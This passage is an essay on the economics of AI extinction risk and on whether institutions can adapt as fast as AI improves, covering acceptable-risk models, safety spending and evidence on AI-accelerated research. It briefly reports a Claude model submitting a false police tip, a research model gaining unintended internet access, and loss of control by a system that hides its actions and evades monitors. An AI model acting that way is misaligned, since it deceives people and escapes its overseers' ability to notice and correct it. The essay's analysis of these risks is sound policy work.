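Suppose *γ* is 2, as in the interest-rate formula, so that an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time people's consumption halves. To find what an extra dollar in an uncertain future is worth, an economist multiplies the chance of each possible collapse by the dollar's value in that collapse and adds up the results. If each further halving is eight times less likely than the last, each term is half the one before and the sum is finite, but if each is only three times less likely, the terms keep growing and the sum is infinite. Weitzman showed that when people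 have to learn about the climate from limited data, the probability of worse and worse collapses can fall slowly enough to make the sum infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything now to have slightly more in a catastrophe.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. It disappears once an economist puts a finite value on the survival of civilization, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

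William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and preferences. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society would then pay almost any amount to remove a vanishingly small risk, which is not how people behave. He also argued that governments can respond as they learn. In his climate model, catastrophe occurred only if the climate was very sensitive, the damage was very severe and governments failed to act.

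For AI, Nordhaus's first reply is convincing. Economic models usually treat the loss from extinction as large but finite, so a tiny probability of it does not automatically outweigh everything else. His second reply is weaker, because it depends on having decades to notice trouble and change course. Unlike climate change, AI also has a fat tail of good outcomes. How much those outcomes should count depends on whether the well-being people can get from consumption has a limit.

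### How much extinction risk is worth taking

Some economists have turned the problem around. Instead of estimating the risk of extinction, they calculate how high it would have to be before society should turn the technology down. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a model in which AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year. Society should keep using it until

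*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at 6 for the United States today, since people there consume about $40,000 a year and the risks they accept imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying.

If *δ* is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows to 55 times its starting level and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With *γ* = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk. If *δ* is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

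Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, asks the same question with growth of 30% a year and future well-being discounted at 3%. The table shows the highest risk that society should accept in each case. (Jones used 1.01 for *γ* instead of exactly 1.)

| Model | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 1.5 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
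|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 35% | not given | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | not given | 29% | 26.5% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | not given |

The lowest figure is about one in 87,000. It falls below one in 200,000 if AI that was safe at first also has a 0.003% chance of causing extinction 50 years later. Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, summarized the acceptable risk as less than one in 100,000.

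Much of the variation comes from *γ*. When *γ* is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are fairly close to it. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, Americans already have six-sevenths of the most well-being that consumption could give them, and even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. When *γ* is 1 or less, there is no limit, and enough growth can justify almost any risk.

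But *γ* cannot explain why the two models differ so much when both set it at 2. The main reason is the value assigned to life. In Jones's model, life would no longer be worth living if consumption fell to a seventh of today's level. The figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level would be $1 a year. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If Growiec and Prettner's model used Jones's value of life, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.001% to about 8%.

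Jones's value is better supported because it comes from the risks people accept in practice, so the one-in-100,000 figure is weak evidence about how much risk society should take. In the later version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner prefer a *γ* of 1.5, which gives 0.28%, but this also implies a very high value of life. Even so, the true limit may be lower than Jones's figures, because his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people think extinction is much worse.

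Medical progress strongly affects how much extinction risk is acceptable, because longer lives and extinction both change people's chances of being alive. In Jones's model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who would never risk death for a bigger house might risk it for another century of life. If AI brings only wealth, a society that cares more about the distant future should accept less risk. If AI also halves the death rate, concern for future generations can favor taking the risk, because every later generation would live longer too. The acceptable risk rises above 90% if, in addition, consumption becomes infinite and society barely discounts the future. That figure is hard to take seriously as advice, but it shows how much the acceptable risk depends on what AI would do for health.

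These limits can help a government that has only a range of estimates. The median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.38% for the specialists and 3% for the AI experts, are both below Jones's limit of 4.9% and above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%. The two groups could therefore agree on what to do under either model, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight, but a government would still have to choose between the models.

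### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that would have killed roughly 0.3% of people.

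In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people valued a future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending would be 29.5% of GDP.

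Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs. But in 33% of them, society should spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1%, or making safety spending only a fifth as effective, would be enough to reduce optimal spending to zero. Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be near this scale, so the model is a stronger argument for finding that out than for spending 16% of GDP immediately.

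Growiec and Prettner reach much higher figures, partly because they assume the spending would eliminate the risk. Even with logarithmic utility, the society in their model would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Pethokoukis objects that Growiec and Prettner's conclusions depend on assumptions about risk and the value of the future that nobody can prove. That is true, but anyone who decides to go ahead with AI has to make assumptions about the same things. He also complains that they pay too little attention to the dangers people already face without AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might help to prevent. Growiec and Prettner do consider these dangers. They estimate that humanity would last for at least several hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might cut this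 by a factor of 10 to 100. They argue that unsafe AI would probably reduce it to decades. However, this comparison assumes that AI is as dangerous as they fear, which is the point in dispute.

Pethokoukis prefers to proceed carefully and adjust as the technology develops, but he thinks a large, federally funded research program on AI safety might be warranted. Such spending is easier to justify than a ban because it does not require society to give up the benefits of AI.

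## Whether adaptation can keep pace with AI

Pethokoukis's advice to proceed carefully and adjust depends on premise 4, that responses will come in time and people can correct their mistakes. For any particular harm, this requires four things:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. People identify its cause well enough to know what to change.
3. They agree on a response and apply it before the harm grows too large.
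4. Society survives the first mistake and is still able to respond.

One failure is enough to defeat adaptation. With leaded gasoline, that failure was a slow response. The United States took about seventy years to act fully on Henderson's warning.

### The cost of a delay

If a harm doubles every *D* months and the response takes *T* months, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the response takes effect. Suppose a new kind of fraud has 1,000 victims a month when legislators start work on a law against it, and that number doubles every three months. If the law takes two years, the number doubles eight times, to 256,000 victims a month.

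| Harm doubles every | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The growth depends only on the ratio between the time it takes to pass the law and the time it takes the fraud to double. Passing the law in one year instead of two would cut the growth from 256-fold to 16-fold, and so would slowing the fraud until it doubled every six months. Faster institutions can therefore substitute for slower AI, at least for harms of this kind. Setting triggers in advance is one way to make institutions faster.

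A harm cannot keep doubling indefinitely. In a country of 340 million people, a harm that already affects more than about 1.3 million cannot grow 256-fold. Still, an ordinary law can realistically take two years. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later. But in March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within three weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, because everyone could see the harm and few people disputed its cause. Private responses can be faster still, since a bank can change how it checks payments without new legislation.

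### Decades or a few years

Korinek wants governments to act now because AI may leave only a few years to adapt, whereas earlier technologies left decades. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, he said that we "cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation". Electricity took about 40 years to spread. If a government needs three years to notice a problem, pass a law and see how it works, 40 years allows 13 attempts, but five years allows only one. A country that adapted well to electricity might have done so by correcting a dozen bad laws.

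In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organizational change to set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds, with limits at each stage. If they are right, an AI laboratory could double its rate of progress without halving the time that nurses or accountants have to adjust.

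This is a good reply to Korinek on employment, because an employer has to reorganize its work before it can do without its staff. It is a weaker reply on harms caused by people who ignore the rules. A swindler can clone a voice without waiting for anyone's approval, and the victim need not have adopted AI. Slow organizations are also slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a useful AI system may be just as slow to replace computers that AI has made easier to attack.

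Kapoor and colleagues want to ease the bottlenecks. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and they want serious reform of institutions. Faster testing would bring cures sooner, but similar reforms elsewhere could remove some of the delay that gives people time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues concede that slowing change can give people valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They and Korinek both want institutions to prepare, and differ mainly over how long the preparation can take.

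### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

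The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024, but warned that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between the two kinds of task. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

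Even so, a doubling implies that AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If computing power matters as much as labor and grows no faster than before, tripling the researchers' output takes nine times the labor, because output then rises with the square root of labor. Cotra estimates that AI multiplies researchers' labor by 4 to 9, rising to perhaps 10 as they use up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

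How much time is left to adapt depends on whether the acceleration compounds. A level of AI that was 16 years away at the old pace would be eight years away at a steady double pace, but little more than three years away if the pace is double this year and then doubles again every year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Chan and Huamani report that METR also understood that AI could not yet contribute highly significant work to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. The evidence that AI is speeding up research is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the speed-up will keep growing.

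OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. Between March and October 2026, the share of delegated research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed. Success in October varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such measures, because research has many bottlenecks.

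Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The index is better evidence than his remark, though the remark is more recent. Together they suggest that the speed-up at Anthropic may not yet be typical of the industry.

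Forecasters disagree even more. In its November update, the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts concern somewhat different events, but the gap matters for policy because a government that needs three years for each attempt would have time for four before 2040 and none before 2028.

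Specialists have also misjudged the pace over much shorter periods. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Such errors are a reason to be less confident in any timetable, including the assumption that there will be time to learn.

### Noticing and responding

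Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found that its public report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

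A small incident illustrates the same difficulty in noticing problems. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". This should have been an easy case, since Anthropic runs the model and can record what it does. The tip was marked as spam and probably did little harm. But a harm that doubled every three months would have grown by nearly 60% before anyone began to discuss a response.

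OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is fast because OpenAI controls the computers and has decided in advance how to stop them, but it can't stop a model that someone else is running. The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. If noticing takes two months, as it did in Philadelphia, the halt accounts for less than 0.001% of the total delay.

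Companies can also respond quickly on a larger scale when the decision is theirs alone. After finding the Philadelphia tip and other unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A government would usually have to persuade legislators and the affected companies before imposing such a rule on everyone.

### Which harms people can adapt to

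Adaptation works best for harms that are slow, visible and local, and worst for those that are sudden or permanent. A slow harm leaves time to respond, a visible one is easier to trace to its cause, and a local one leaves other places able to help and learn from the mistake. The main dangers people associate with AI vary widely in these respects.

| Effect | Noticed early? | Cause clear? | Response in time? | First mistake survivable? |
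|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Partly | Often disputed | Likely if gradual | Yes |
| Fraud | Usually, after the first victims | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Sometimes | Sometimes slow to trace | Only if defenses are ready | Usually |
| Concentration of power | Often only in part | Disputed | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Loss of control | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Doubtful | Perhaps not |

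**Job loss** mostly meets the conditions, but its cause is hard to establish. Researchers can detect a fall in hiring without agreeing that AI is responsible, as the dispute over payroll data showed. They also disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. A government can pay people who lose work without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause if it wants to change how firms use AI.

Adaptation is well suited to fraud because victims complain and businesses have money to lose. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent swindlers about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues. The firm survived the loss, and other firms could respond by confirming large payments through a second channel. Individuals have fewer defenses, and some never recover their savings, so the first victims can bear most of the losses even if society adapts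 successfully.

A cyberattack can succeed even when a fix already exists. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix for current versions of Windows two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. AI that finds weaknesses faster would leave them less time to do so. AI can also help defenders, and OpenAI cites protecting critical infrastructure as one reason to automate research. Defenders gain the advantage only if organizations install fixes as quickly as attackers find weaknesses.

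**Concentration of power** is harder to correct because it weakens the people who would have to respond. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. That correction took three decades and depended on courts the company did not control. Past rulers and monopolists also needed many people to work for them, and those people had some power to refuse. A company or government whose AI did the work of officials and soldiers would depend much less on people's cooperation. If it used its power to control elections and courts, there might be no one left who could take that power away.

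**Loss of control** over an AI system could meet none of the conditions for adaptation. A capable system might hide what it was doing, and people might not survive to respond. Smaller failures give some warning. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for about 11 days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Such failures help people prepare if later ones resemble them, but people are least likely to see the failures of a system that can evade its monitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that month that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

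### When restrictions prevent learning

Supporters of adaptation can reply that early restrictions also remove experience that societies learn from. A bank that has never encountered a cloned voice will be poorly prepared to recognize one. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access is a small example. It prevents the company's evaluations from causing more incidents like the one in Philadelphia, but testers will also learn less about how its models behave on real websites. If customers later give similar models internet access, the public may be the first to encounter some of the same mistakes.

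The reply is strongest where the harms are survivable and the lessons stay useful. Rapid progress can make lessons out of date. If companies release a new generation of models every six months, a two-year study of chatbots in schools will be four generations behind when it ends, compared with one generation if they release every two years.

Slowing the development of new models is therefore different from restricting the use of existing ones. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped for a slowdown. During a slowdown, schools, banks and hospitals could keep using current models and would have longer to learn from each one, but they would gain no experience of more powerful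 models and would wait longer for their benefits. A ban on use would also stop them from learning by using current models, so it is much harder to justify for harms that people can notice and repair.
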